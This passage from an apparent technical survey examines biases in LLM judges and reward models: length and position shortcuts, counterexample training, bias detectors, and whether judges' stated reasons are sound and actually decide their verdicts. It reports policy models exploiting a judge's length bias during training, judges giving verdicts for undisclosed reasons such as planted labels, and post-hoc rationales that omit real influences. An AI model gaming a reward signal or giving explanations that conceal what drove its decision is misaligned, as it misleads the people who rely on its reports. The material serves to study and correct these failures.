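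One remedy is to train only on pairs of similar length. JudgeBiasBench uses a similar filter in its tests of other biases, excluding pairs in which the worse response is more than twice as long as the better one. A developer who filters training pairs this way should then run the length rule again, because the slightly longer response may still win too often.

Even perfect matching on length and style has the same weakness as balancing the A and B labels, because it doesn't penalise a judge that already relies on the shortcut. None of the experiments here tests matching as a training method.

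Counterexamples, pairs in which the shorter response is better, penalise a judge for favouring longer responses. If the longer response wins 65 of every 100 pairs, the developer can add 30 counterexamples or discard 30 of the 65. Either change reduces the accuracy of always choosing the longer response to 50%. Discarding pairs takes less work, but it may remove pairs in which the extra detail made the response better.

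Chen, Yao and colleagues generated about 13,000 crossed pairs for their judges. They used tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a partial solution, to produce short and long solutions, both correct and incorrect, and then paired correct solutions with incorrect ones in all four combinations of length. Adding these pairs to the fine-tuning data barely changed the 4-billion-parameter judge's preference for short solutions. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct verdicts and formatting reduced it much more, raising accuracy on long correct solutions from 6.5% to 41.9% while lowering accuracy on short correct ones from 97.9% to 80.3%. The average of the two rose from 52.2% to 61.1%, so the judge also became better at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones.

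This is the clearest evidence that a verdict-based reward can reduce a length bias when the training pairs contradict it. However, it isn't a clean comparison of training methods, because crossed pairs made up nearly half of the reinforcement-learning data but only about 8% of the fine-tuning data. The researchers also didn't report a reinforcement-learning run on public pairs alone, and these judges gave verdicts without written reasons.

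### When a judge learns to oppose the cue

If the counterexamples outnumber the other pairs, the judge can reverse its preference. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Making Bias Non-Predictive* with claims about majority opinion, such as "90% of people choose X". They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on multiple-choice questions and measured how often adding a claim left the model's answer unchanged.

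| Training | Answers unchanged when the claim is wrong (%) | Answers unchanged when the claim is right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 90.4 |
| Claim always wrong | 84.2 | 71.2 |
| Claim right half the time | 80.0 | 89.7 |

The model trained only on wrong claims learned to discount the majority even when it was right. Balanced training made the model more resistant to wrong claims and barely hurt its performance when the claims were right.

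But balanced data alone didn't produce this result. When the researchers rewarded only accuracy, the model was indistinguishable from the untrained one. This fits the earlier analysis of position bias on balanced data.

The full method adds a bonus $\gamma_1$ for resisting a wrong claim, a penalty of the same size for following one, and a penalty $\gamma_2$ for a wrong answer when the claim is right. A developer could use the same terms for length, treating the longer response as the one the cue supports. On balanced pairs, the expected rewards of always following and always opposing the cue would be

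$$R_{\text{follow}} = \frac{1-\gamma_1}{2}, \qquad R_{\text{oppose}} = \frac{1+\gamma_1-\gamma_2}{2}.$$

These are equal only when $\gamma_2 = 2\gamma_1$. If $\gamma_2$ is smaller, always picking the shorter response earns more than always picking the longer one, so a carelessly chosen bonus could create the opposite bias.

The training used by Wang, Zhao and colleagues also improved resistance to irrelevant information and false claims of authority, but not to position bias. They didn't test length. A developer therefore shouldn't expect training against one cue to remove a preference for long answers.

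### Adding misleading cues to the training data

Zhou and colleagues tried a broader version of the counterexample method. For biases such as length and formatting, they kept the preferred response from an existing pair and had GPT-4o write a worse one that contained subtle errors but prominently displayed the chosen cue. GPT-4o then checked whether the original response was still better, and the researchers discarded the 11.9% of generated examples that failed.

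They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of these pairs and ordinary ones, first with a small set of judgments written by GPT-4o and then with GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict, minus 0.5 if the format was wrong. The scores below are percentages, and those for JudgeBench and RM-Bench are consistent accuracy.

| Training pairs | Accuracy without added cue | Accuracy with added cue | Bias sensitivity | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
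|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 | 37.1 | 45.8 |
| Ordinary only | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 53.4 | 61.8 |
| One with a cue for every four ordinary | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| Equal numbers | 71.3 | 78.2 | 11.9 | 48.0 | 56.5 |

Training on one pair with a cue for every four ordinary pairs nearly halved bias sensitivity compared with ordinary training. Using equal numbers of each did not reduce it further and lowered scores on the general tests.

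Judging by the accuracy columns, training on the mixture seems to have overcorrected. A judge that ignored the cues should do about equally well with and without them. The judge trained on ordinary pairs did 8.2 points worse when the cues were present, but the one trained on the mixture did 5.3 points better. For length and formatting, the cue was on the worse response in both the added training pairs and the test pairs. The second judge may therefore have learned to treat length or attractive formatting as a sign of a bad answer. A test with the cue on the better response would show whether it had, but Zhou and colleagues don't report one.

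### A separate bias detector

A developer who can't retrain a judge can use a second model to check its verdicts. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained the Reasoning-based Bias Detector for this purpose. It takes the two responses and the judge's verdict, writes an analysis, and classifies the verdict as biased or unbiased. If the verdict is classified as biased, the judge evaluates the responses again with the analysis in its prompt. This repeats until the detector finds no bias, up to a set limit.

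The length-bias test used school mathematics problems. In the biased version, the correct option was only the final answer, about 2 tokens long, while the wrong option was a worked solution averaging 139 tokens. With an 8-billion-parameter detector, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 91.2%, and Claude-3.5-Haiku's rose from 22.6% to 87.0%. The average gain across eight judges was 37.2 points.

A detector trained on such pairs could succeed by flagging an error whenever the judge picked the longer option. To check for this, Yang, Bao and colleagues built a test in which the longer answer was always correct. A detector trained to give only a yes-or-no label fell to zero accuracy, while a version that wrote an analysis remained accurate. Developers who add counterexamples should run a similar reversed test.

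Much of the gain may come from the detector, a model that is good at mathematics, working out which answer is correct for the judge. GPT-4o's accuracy was 76.4% when it received only the detector's label and 91.2% when it received the full analysis. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker judge, reached 92.0% with the detector's help, slightly more than GPT-4o.

The improvement was much smaller on existing tests. With the 8-billion-parameter detector, the judges' average accuracy in the length-bias tests rose from 70.5% to 72.6% on JudgeBench and from 68.1% to 69.1% on LLMBar, a test of instruction-following. A 14-billion-parameter detector raised the averages to 77.3% and 79.2%. The smaller detector adds about 1.5 seconds per example, so a developer might use it only for pairs where the judge picked the much longer response.

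### Cues that synthetic pairs leave behind

Methods for generating preference pairs can introduce new cues. In Zhou and colleagues' data, GPT-4o wrote all the worse responses added for length and formatting, while the better ones came from an existing dataset. A judge could earn reward by recognising GPT-4o's style. This cue can't explain the improvement on the length and formatting tests, where Gemini rewrote both responses, but it could affect how the judge evaluates GPT-4o's answers elsewhere. Having the same model write both responses in a pair would remove it.

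In some training pairs, such as the synthetic ones that Whitehouse and colleagues used, the worse response answers an altered version of the question. The judge may then need only to check which response is on topic. A judge should notice an irrelevant answer, but that skill won't help it choose between two relevant ones. To estimate how much reward this shortcut can earn, a developer can check how often a rule that picks the response sharing more words with the prompt is right. If the rule does well, the training set needs more pairs in which both responses address the right question but differ in correctness.

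The developer should repeat the whole audit after each change, because removing one cue can make a judge rely more on another. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of test responses can't distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or goes too far. The responses also change once another model trains against the judge. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, says that the model's developers tested for length bias and tried to reduce it before training, but it often appeared anyway during training. They therefore monitored response length throughout and recalibrated the judge whenever the model began to exploit the bias.

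## Checking whether the stated reasons are sound

The checks described so far cover only verdicts. A judge could pass all of them and still give false or irrelevant reasons. Three papers from 2026 test for this by comparing a judge's rationale with reference reasons for the same pair, given by human annotators or a stronger model.

### Counting the human reasons that a judge recovers

Alibaba's Qwen team built the most detailed of these tests in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. It uses 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human annotators explain their preferences in writing. GPT-5 split the annotators' comments into single, specific reasons and dropped vague remarks, repetitions and points on which the annotators contradicted each other. The team kept pairs with three to seven reasons, with an average of 4.37 per pair.

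The judge lists five reasons of its own before giving its verdict. An evaluator model then scores how fully each one expresses each human reason, from 0 for a missing or vague point to 1 for a full match. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score between human reason $i$ and the judge's reason $j$, and let $H_k$ be the number of human reasons for pair $k$. The judge's rationale consistency over $N$ pairs is

$$\mathrm{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{H_k}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij},$$

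where $\pi$ is a matching that uses each reason at most once. This rule stops a judge from earning credit for several human reasons with one broad remark, such as "B follows the instructions better". Reasons that match nothing carry no penalty, so the score reflects how many of the human reasons the judge found, and a judge can score well while also making false claims.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for short ads for a product called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress and a limit of 100. The annotators preferred Response B and gave four reasons: Response A leaves out the product's name, uses hashtags and exceeds 100 characters, while B omits the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also picks B, but its stated reasons are that B labels its ads "Under 100 Characters", uses emoji and separates the ads clearly. It doesn't check the length itself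 and gives none of the four human reasons. The larger model, o3, picks B too and gives three of the four, missing only the hashtags.

Of the 19 models the team tested, even the best recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. Rationale consistency was almost 50% lower for o3-mini than for o3, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. The paper calls this "deceptive alignment", meaning only that a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually means that a model hides its real aims during training.

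### Checking correct verdicts for the decisive reason

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, use a pass-or-fail test instead. They measure spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts whose rationale misses the reasons given in a reference judgment. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the rationale for pair $i$ matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. With $v_i$ for the judge's verdict and $v_i^*$ for the gold label,

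$$\text{spurious correctness} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[v_i=v_i^* \text{ and } m_i=0]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[v_i=v_i^*]}.$$

To decide whether a rationale matches, Google's Gemini 3 Pro first identifies the factors that decided the reference judgment, then checks whether the judge's rationale explicitly names them. In the paper's example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly picks the first reply but gives its bulleted list as the reason. The rationale fails because the deciding factor in the reference judgment was the reply's empathy.

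*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compares judges' rationales with the annotators' comments in HelpSteer3. A model extracts the main points from both texts and measures their overlap with an F1 score, so points that only the judge makes also lower the score. The share of correct verdicts with flawed reasons was 44.24% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

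These levels depend heavily on the measure. Lai and colleagues put Gemini 2.5 Pro's spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 at 12.4%, less than half of the other paper's figure. A single number is therefore weak evidence of how often a judge reasons badly. Comparing one judge before and after training, with the same references and checker, is more informative.

### Before and after outcome-only training

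The Qwen team made such a comparison in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, training a Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3 with GRPO and the verdict-match reward. The judge's rationale consistency fell by 16% on the HelpSteer3 test, from 0.2505 to 0.2108, and by 30%, from 0.2385 to 0.1677, on 207 creative-writing pairs, which cover a different kind of task and have comments from different annotators.

This decline did not show in the verdicts. The team also trained a second judge, rewarding its reasons as well as its verdicts, and the two judges earned almost the same reward for their verdicts throughout training.

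Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on a mix of chat, code and mathematics pairs. They also rewarded only the verdict, but used Proximal Policy Optimization instead of GRPO. The table shows results before and after training, in percent, for HelpSteer3, PPE-Preference and RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. The last column is the share of all pairs on which the judge gave both a correct verdict and a matching rationale.

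| Test | Judge | Correct verdicts | Spurious correctness | Correct verdict and matching rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 8B | 72.9 → 72.9 | 45.8 → 44.6 | 39.5 → 40.4 |
| HelpSteer3 | 14B | 74.1 → 75.5 | 40.0 → 46.9 | 44.5 → 40.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 8B | 82.7 → 89.2 | 24.6 → 25.9 | 62.4 → 66.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 14B | 87.9 → 88.1 | 20.1 → 29.0 | 70.2 → 62.5 |
| PPE-Preference | 8B | 62.2 → 63.7 | 45.2 → 47.4 | 34.1 → 33.5 |
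| PPE-Preference | 14B | 65.2 → 65.7 | 36.9 → 45.7 | 41.1 → 35.6 |

The larger judge's spurious correctness rose by 7 to 9 points on every test, while its accuracy rose by at most 1.4 points. The smaller judge's spurious correctness changed by at most about 2 points, and on RewardBench 2 it gave more correct verdicts with matching rationales than before.

Before training, the larger judge gave better rationales than the smaller one on all three tests. After training, it had lost most or all of that advantage, and the two were within about 3 points of each other. Lai and colleagues conclude that rewarding only the verdict encourages superficial judging. Their 14-billion-parameter results support this much better than their 8-billion-parameter results.

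Spurious correctness can also rise without any rationale getting worse, if training adds correct verdicts on hard pairs and the judge can't explain those verdicts. This effect is too small to account for the larger judge's result on HelpSteer3. Even if all of the extra 1.4 points of correct verdicts had mismatched rationales, spurious correctness would have risen only from 40.0% to about 41%. The share of all pairs with a correct verdict and a matching rationale also fell, by 4.4 points.

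Neither paper reports how much these results vary across repeated training runs, so some differences could be due to chance. But the larger judge's decline appears on three tests, and two groups found declines using different training algorithms and measures. Both groups started from Qwen3 models, and other model families might behave differently.

### From finding faults to giving praise

The Qwen team also used DeepSeek-R1 to check each of the judge's reasons for seven flaws, such as contradicting another reason or making a claim that nobody could verify from the responses. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other changed the most, rising from 17.76% to 61.97% after outcome-only training. Reasons about style alone and unverifiable reasons also became more common. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports fewer reasons that cite specific evidence,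 such as the location of an error, and a larger number of general ones, such as "the code has a logical error".

The vocabulary of a judge in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* fits this pattern. After outcome-only training, its critiques contained 1,633 different adjectives and verbs and relied on words like "comprehensive" and "clear". A judge also rewarded for matching human comments used 4,436, and wrote "incorrect" and "unusable" more often. But both judges had already been trained, so the comparison doesn't show whether outcome-only training narrowed the first judge's vocabulary or the extra reward widened the second's.

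The shift towards praise makes the fall in rationale consistency harder to interpret. GPT-5 prepared the human reasons under instructions to keep only problems and errors. A judge that used to write "B leaves out a section" and now writes "A has every section" may be responding to the same difference, but its new wording matches a list of faults less closely.

In one of the team's own cases, two responses list the fighting moves of a video-game character, and one of the three human reasons is that Response B lacks a section on unique abilities. The judge recovered that reason before training. After outcome-only training, it praised Response A for including all the required sections and got no credit. Some of the measured decline may therefore come from a change in wording.

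This explanation fits Lai and colleagues' results less well, because their reference judgments list the strengths and weaknesses of both responses. A change in wording can also do harm by itself, because a developer who reads that one response is "clear and comprehensive" doesn't learn what is wrong with the other.

A result from Sun and colleagues suggests that training on verdicts doesn't always make rationales worse. They tested a judge on the Qwen team's HelpSteer3 pairs, using a score that also gives more credit when the matching reasons come early in the list. The score rose from 0.2059 to 0.2212 after training that left out the pairs chosen specifically for better reasons. However, they trained the judge by imitation and then preference optimisation, and GPT-4o wrote some of the judgments, so the judge had good rationales to copy. Outcome-only reinforcement learning doesn't provide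 these.

### When several reasons are sound

The main objection to all three measures is that a verdict can have more than one good reason. Sun and colleagues point out that a rationale may differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it while relying on unsupported claims.

The scoring rules can make this problem worse. The reward in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* treats a rationale as sound only if its F1 score is above 0.5. Suppose an annotator gives one main reason, and the judge gives that reason plus two others that are equally sound. One third of the judge's reasons match, and the judge has found all of the human ones, so

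$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \tfrac13 \times 1}{\tfrac13 + 1} = 0.5,$$

and the rationale fails. The Qwen team's measure has a different limit. When a pair has seven human reasons and the judge may give only five, its score can't exceed 5/7, or 71%, even if every reason matches.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o list the important issues in 500 pairs without showing it any judge's rationale. It recovered 30% of the issues in the human references, and 42% of the issues it listed matched a human one. A judge can therefore score low because it mentioned different issues, even if its reasons were sound. It would be better to compare a judge's score with how many of one annotator's reasons a second annotator gives independently, since we shouldn't expect a judge to agree with people more often than people agree with each other.

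Lai and colleagues acknowledge the objection but call it more theoretical than practical. They argue that strong models rarely fail their test, so most pairs must have a fairly objective reason behind the preference. With thinking on, GPT-5's spurious correctness is 11.7% on HelpSteer3, 3.4% on RewardBench 2 and 6.9% on PPE-Preference.

GPT-5's low failure rate is reasonable evidence against the claim that alternative reasons explain most of the failures. If they did, GPT-5 should fail more often too. But strong models may agree with the reference partly because they learned from similar data. They may also mention more points, which gives them a better chance of including the decisive one.

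*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) describes a check that doesn't use a reference. A model receives the two responses, the correct verdict and the judge's rationale. The rationale passes if it identifies a specific, substantive strength or weakness. It fails if it only calls a response "more accurate" or discusses its formatting.

Sun and colleagues check whether the claims in a rationale are true, whether it covers the important issues and whether its reasons support the verdict. They combined these checks into one score and tested it by editing 2,000 judgments. The score fell for 89.5% of the judgments with invented evidence but for only 67.4% of those with important issues removed. It also fell for 20.5% of the judgments where they added only true but irrelevant details.

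Checking reasons without human references depends more on the checking model's own judgment. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports a small test in which the researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 36 of the labels when asked directly whether each critique was correct, and with 45 when it compared the critique's main points with those in the human comments. Human references thus seem worth using where they exist, despite their limits.

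### References written by a model

In Lai and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro also writes the reference judgments. For HelpSteer3, Gemini merges the annotators' comments into one judgment, so the reasons still come from people. RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference have labels but no comments, so Gemini receives the gold label and explains why the preferred response is better.

An explanation produced this way may not be the real reason for the label. This is a particular problem on PPE-Preference, where Gemini 3 Pro, as the judge, agreed with the gold label on only 62.7% of pairs. Many of its explanations for this dataset therefore presumably support verdicts it wouldn't have reached without the label.

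Gemini 3 Pro also has the lowest spurious correctness of any model in the paper, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3, 1.7% on RewardBench 2 and 1.6% on PPE-Preference. It may be the best at explaining its verdicts, but its rationales are also likely to resemble references it wrote itself. Its verdicts don't show a similar lead in accuracy, and on PPE-Preference they were less accurate than those of the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 69.8%.

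This bias matters less in the before-and-after comparison, because the judge is a Qwen model both times. It could still affect the result if training made the judge's wording less like Gemini's. The HelpSteer3 figures are the safest of the three, because their references are based on human comments.

### How well the measures agree with people

Lai and colleagues had people repeat Gemini's matching on 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct HelpSteer3 verdicts. Gemini's F1 score, measured against the human decisions, was 0.904. A checker that passed every rationale would score 0.75 if about 60% of them matched, as in the full test. The result supports Gemini's matching but doesn't validate the references, because the people compared the rationales with the same ones.

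The 49-case test in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* is more direct, because its hand-made labels record whether each critique was correct. The measure agreed with those labels in 45 cases, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 81% to 97%. It is accurate enough to show that flawed reasons are common, but not to distinguish two judges that differ by a few points.

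The same paper's comparison with mathematics also calls for some caution, because it checks mathematical reasoning against worked solutions but checks judge models' rationales against annotators' opinions. People choose different things to mention when they explain a preference, which may account for some of the large difference between the two tasks.

The Qwen team tested its measure by changing the evaluator. A non-reasoning Qwen model and DeepSeek-R1 gave almost identical scores across the judges, with an $R^2$ of 0.983. The models also ranked similarly on HelpSteer3 and on the creative-writing pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.85. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports that the researchers inspected 93 of GPT-5's lists of human reasons and found that the lists reflected the original comments. These checks show that the measure is stable, although two evaluators can still make the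 same mistakes.

Repeating the before-and-after test requires far more than 50 examples. Detecting a rise in spurious correctness from 40% to 47% takes roughly 800 correct verdicts from each version of the judge, assuming an 80% chance of detection and the usual 5% significance level. A smaller hand-labelled sample is still useful for testing the checker, which should preferably come from a different model family than both the judge and the model that wrote the references.

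### What the judge leaves out of its reasons

Lai and colleagues report that models produce fewer spurious verdicts when they think before answering. On HelpSteer3, thinking lowered the rate from 20.5% to 11.7% for GPT-5, from 15.7% to 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 44.8% to 34.9% for Qwen3-4B.

DeepSeek-V3.2 is an exception that the paper doesn't discuss alongside this claim. With thinking, its spurious correctness rose from 24.9% to 29.5% on HelpSteer3, from 13.9% to 18.9% on RewardBench 2 and from 24.0% to 26.2% on PPE-Preference. Its verdicts became slightly more accurate on all three tests.

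One possible explanation is that DeepSeek compares the responses carefully while thinking and then writes a less complete summary. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measures only the final critiques and excludes the longer reasoning before them. The Qwen team likewise scores only the judge's list of reasons. A judge that finds the decisive error while thinking but leaves it out of the list gets no credit.

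Outcome-only training could therefore make the written reasons worse without harming the comparison behind the verdict. That would fit the Qwen team's finding that the judge's verdict reward held up while its reasons deteriorated. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the team instead interprets the finding as a sign that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher can't rely on lists of reasons, but has to change the reasons, or the facts they refer to, and see whether the verdict changes too.

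## Checking whether the stated reasons decide the verdict

Measuring whether a rationale is sound doesn't show whether it decided the verdict. A judge can choose by length and still give a sound rationale that has no effect on its choice. It can also misread a response and base its verdict on the resulting faulty rationale.

A judge that reasons first produces a rationale $r$ and a verdict $v$ for a prompt $x$ with probability

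$$\pi(r, v \mid x) = \pi(r \mid x)\,\pi(v \mid x, r).$$

The last term contains both $x$ and $r$. The responses can therefore affect the verdict through the rationale or directly, since they stay in the prompt while the judge writes. To find out how much the rationale matters, a researcher has to intervene in one of these ways:

- Add an irrelevant cue to the prompt, then check whether the verdict moves and whether the rationale admits it.
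- Edit, shorten or replace the rationale, then check whether the verdict follows.
- Read or alter the judge's internal activations before it gives the verdict.

### Planted cues

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from ELI5 and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench. The study added invented labels to each pair, such as one dating the first response to 2025 and the other to 1950, then swapped the labels and changed nothing else.

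GPT-4o picked the first ELI5 answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer was labelled 2025, and in 42 when it was labelled 1950. The labels therefore changed at least 30 verdicts, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in these totals. The table gives the net shift in percentage points towards the label named first.

| Labels | GPT-4o, ELI5 | Gemini, ELI5 | GPT-4o, LitBench | Gemini, LitBench |
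|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human or AI author | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Human or unknown author | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Expert or unknown author | 18 | – | – | – |

With only 100 pairs per cell, the smallest shifts could be due to chance. In every condition, the judges' reasons cited qualities such as clarity and completeness and never mentioned a label.

These were general models prompted to give a verdict first and the reason second. The written reason came too late to affect the verdict, so the experiment shows that explanations written afterwards leave out real influences. It doesn't show that a judge trained to reason first would do the same. The same method can be used to test such a judge, but the rates would have to be measured again.

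*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six prompted judges, reports that judges do sometimes mention the labels they are shown. On ELI5, Qwen3-235B mentioned labels about the author's education in 76% of its reasons. On LitBench, it mentioned them in only 13%, although they shifted its choices by 74 points. A judge can also mention a label that has little effect on its verdicts. Qwen3-235B referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its ELI5 reasons, but those labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. An audit therefore has to measure the shift in verdicts as well as search the stated reasons.

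### Evidence before preference

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, turn the planted cue into a formal requirement. If $X$ is the fixed text and $C$ a cue that carries no evidence, the judge should satisfy

$$\Pr(v \mid X, C) = \Pr(v \mid X),$$

and the measurable properties of its explanation shouldn't change either. They prompted five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to compare summaries. Most tests used two paraphrases by the same model, so neither summary was really better. The judges saw the pair with no labels, with labels naming a language model or an older program as the author, with those labels reversed, or with an uninformative badge. In a further condition, the judge saw reversed labels, gave a verdict, and then saw the correct labels.

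The paper also tests a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support them. It can't change the notes afterwards. It then scores each summary from the notes alone, and the total scores determine the verdict.

When the correct labels appeared, judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases with an ordinary prompt and in 5% to 22% with Proof-Before-Preference. The procedure also helped when the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. Padding shifted verdicts towards the longer summary by 4 to 11 points under the ordinary prompt and by at most 2 points under the procedure. A prompt that only listed the four criteria did worse than the ordinary one, shifting verdicts by 9 to 14 points.

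The revision figures need some caution because they count any change of verdict, including changes away from the newly favoured summary. Proof-Before-Preference also produced far more ties, and a tie was the right answer for these pairs. Ties alone can't explain its stability, because judges given the criteria prompt also declared ties on 71% to 84% of unlabelled pairs but still revised 76% to 82% of their verdicts. The paper reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs.

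The paper reports that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the verdict stayed the same. These figures are also hard to accept as printed. Under the paper's formula, they mean that the numerical representations of the two explanations point in largely opposite directions, which is unlikely for two accounts of the same choice.

None of the five judges had been trained with verdict-match rewards, and the ordinary prompt again asked for the verdict first. Part of the benefit may come from writing before deciding, which judges trained with GRPO usually do already. For those judges, a developer could add the stricter steps of quoting evidence and scoring only from the notes.

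A judge can write out the evidence first and still not base its verdict on it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studies judges that investigate the record of an agent's work before ruling on the work. In the most common failure, a judge given a misleading cue investigates, states the correct conclusion in its own words, and then gives the verdict that the cue suggested.

### Swapping internal states

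Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, looked for the point inside the model where the verdict becomes fixed. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and the researchers altered the activations between layers in 41 open judges. For one pair, the test goes like this:

1. Run the judge on the two responses, and again with the responses swapped.
2. At one layer, copy the activations from the swapped run into the original run, at the position where the verdict is due.
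3. Let the original run finish, and record whether its verdict changes.
4. Repeat at other layers to find the earliest one where the copy changes the verdict on most pairs.

The median was 58% of the way through the model's layers. Applying the model's own output layer to the activations revealed the verdict only much later, at about 91%. Both figures are rough because the researchers tested only ten depths and 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

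The 58% refers to layers, not to progress through the rationale. A judge that reasons first writes the whole rationale before it reaches the verdict position, so the activations there may already carry the rationale's conclusions. The result would look the same whether the rationale had decided the verdict or merely accompanied it. An appendix table lists a "CoT pre-commit" fraction of about 0.80, which sounds like a measure of early decisions, but the paper doesn't explain how the researchers obtained it.

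To test for an early decision, a researcher has to read the model's activations before it writes the first word of the rationale. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) did this with general models on ordinary questions. A simple classifier could predict the final answer from those activations, and shifting them along the classifier's direction changed the models' answers. Some of the reasoning after these shifts contained invented facts or a conclusion that its premises didn't support.

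The second step matters because a model can hold information it doesn't use. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the more attractive response is the worse one, Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, while classifiers trained on the judges' activations agreed 84.6% of the time. Much of that agreement came from length and other surface features, but the classifiers still reached 68.6% after the researchers removed those features. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore don't claim that the judges used the information the classifiers found.

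Most of the 41 judges were general models, and a few were fine-tuned. The paper's list includes none of the judges discussed so far that were trained on verdict-match rewards, such as J1 and RM-R1. Several of those have public weights, so a researcher could apply the same method to them.

### Why better accuracy doesn't settle it

Reasoning improves many judges. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) prompted three small Qwen3 models to judge each RewardBench pair in both orders, with thinking mode on and off.

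| Qwen3 model | Thinking | Chat (%) | Hard chat (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Off | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| 0.6B | On | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 |
| 1.7B | Off | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 |
| 1.7B | On | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 |
| 4B | Off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| 4B | On | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

For the 4-billion-parameter model, thinking raised average accuracy by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times the computation. Consistency when the responses were swapped rose from 83.4% to 91.3%, and consistency when the worse response was made longer rose from 73.9% to 83.5%.

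The 10.5-point gain is good evidence that thinking affects some verdicts, since at least that share of them must have changed. But it gives little evidence about the rest, and the same model gained only one point on the chat pairs. A judge could work through the difficult comparisons and decide the others without doing so, while writing a similar-looking rationale each time.

The comparison also changes more than the reasons, because thinking gives the model extra computation before it answers, and a model trained to think may do unusually badly when it can't. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, a control trained to answer directly nearly matched the judge that reasons first. To show that the content of the reasons matters, a researcher has to change that content while keeping the mode and length the same.

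### Replacing the rationale

The simplest edit is to cut the rationale short and ask for a verdict. This removes information as well as reasoning, so a changed verdict is hard to interpret. *CRoS* (2026) shows that the measure can be misleading. Researchers rewarded models when cutting their reasoning short changed the answer. The models then wrote around 350 tokens or fewer, compared with 1,890 under an ordinary reward for correct answers. Their answers depended more on guessing, which the measure counted as greater dependence on the reasoning.

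Edits can also change the output merely by disturbing the expected format. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that this accounted for most of its models' apparent dependence on reasoning, and recommends comparing edited text with meaningless filler.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) observes that when a judge writes its reasons first, it has usually stated its choice before it reaches the verdict, and the verdict then repeats that choice. Changing the concluding sentence from "so A is better" to "so B is better" would probably flip the verdict, but it would only show that the judge can copy. A useful edit removes the conclusion and changes a fact, for instance by moving the historical error in the French Revolution example from Response B to Response A.

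Even then, a judge may be right to ignore the edit. The responses are still in its prompt, so it can check the edited claim against them and find it false. Such a judge is robust, but its rationale isn't a reliable guide to how it reached the verdict.

One experiment changes the evaluation criteria instead of using false claims. In *Judging in Latent Space*, Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a judge whose intermediate steps are vectors instead of words. They changed one criterion so that it favoured a chosen response, recorded the resulting vectors, and inserted them into a run with the original criteria. The judge's preference moved towards the chosen response. A control checked the effect of merely rewording the criterion. The intermediate steps therefore at least partly determined the decision. However, this judge learned by imitating written evaluations, and nobody can read its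 steps directly.

### The same judge before and after training

The decisive experiment would be to run these tests on one judge before and after verdict-match training, but no one appears to have published it for judges of text. In the closest study, *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL models that write a rationale and then rate the quality of an image. They rewarded either a score close to the average human rating or a correct ordering of two images. Neither reward depended on the rationale's content.

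They then replaced each rationale with filler of the same length, or with the judge's rationale for a different image. The table gives rank correlations with human ratings, where 1 means the rankings match exactly and 0 means they are uncorrelated. The last two columns both use the other image's rationale.

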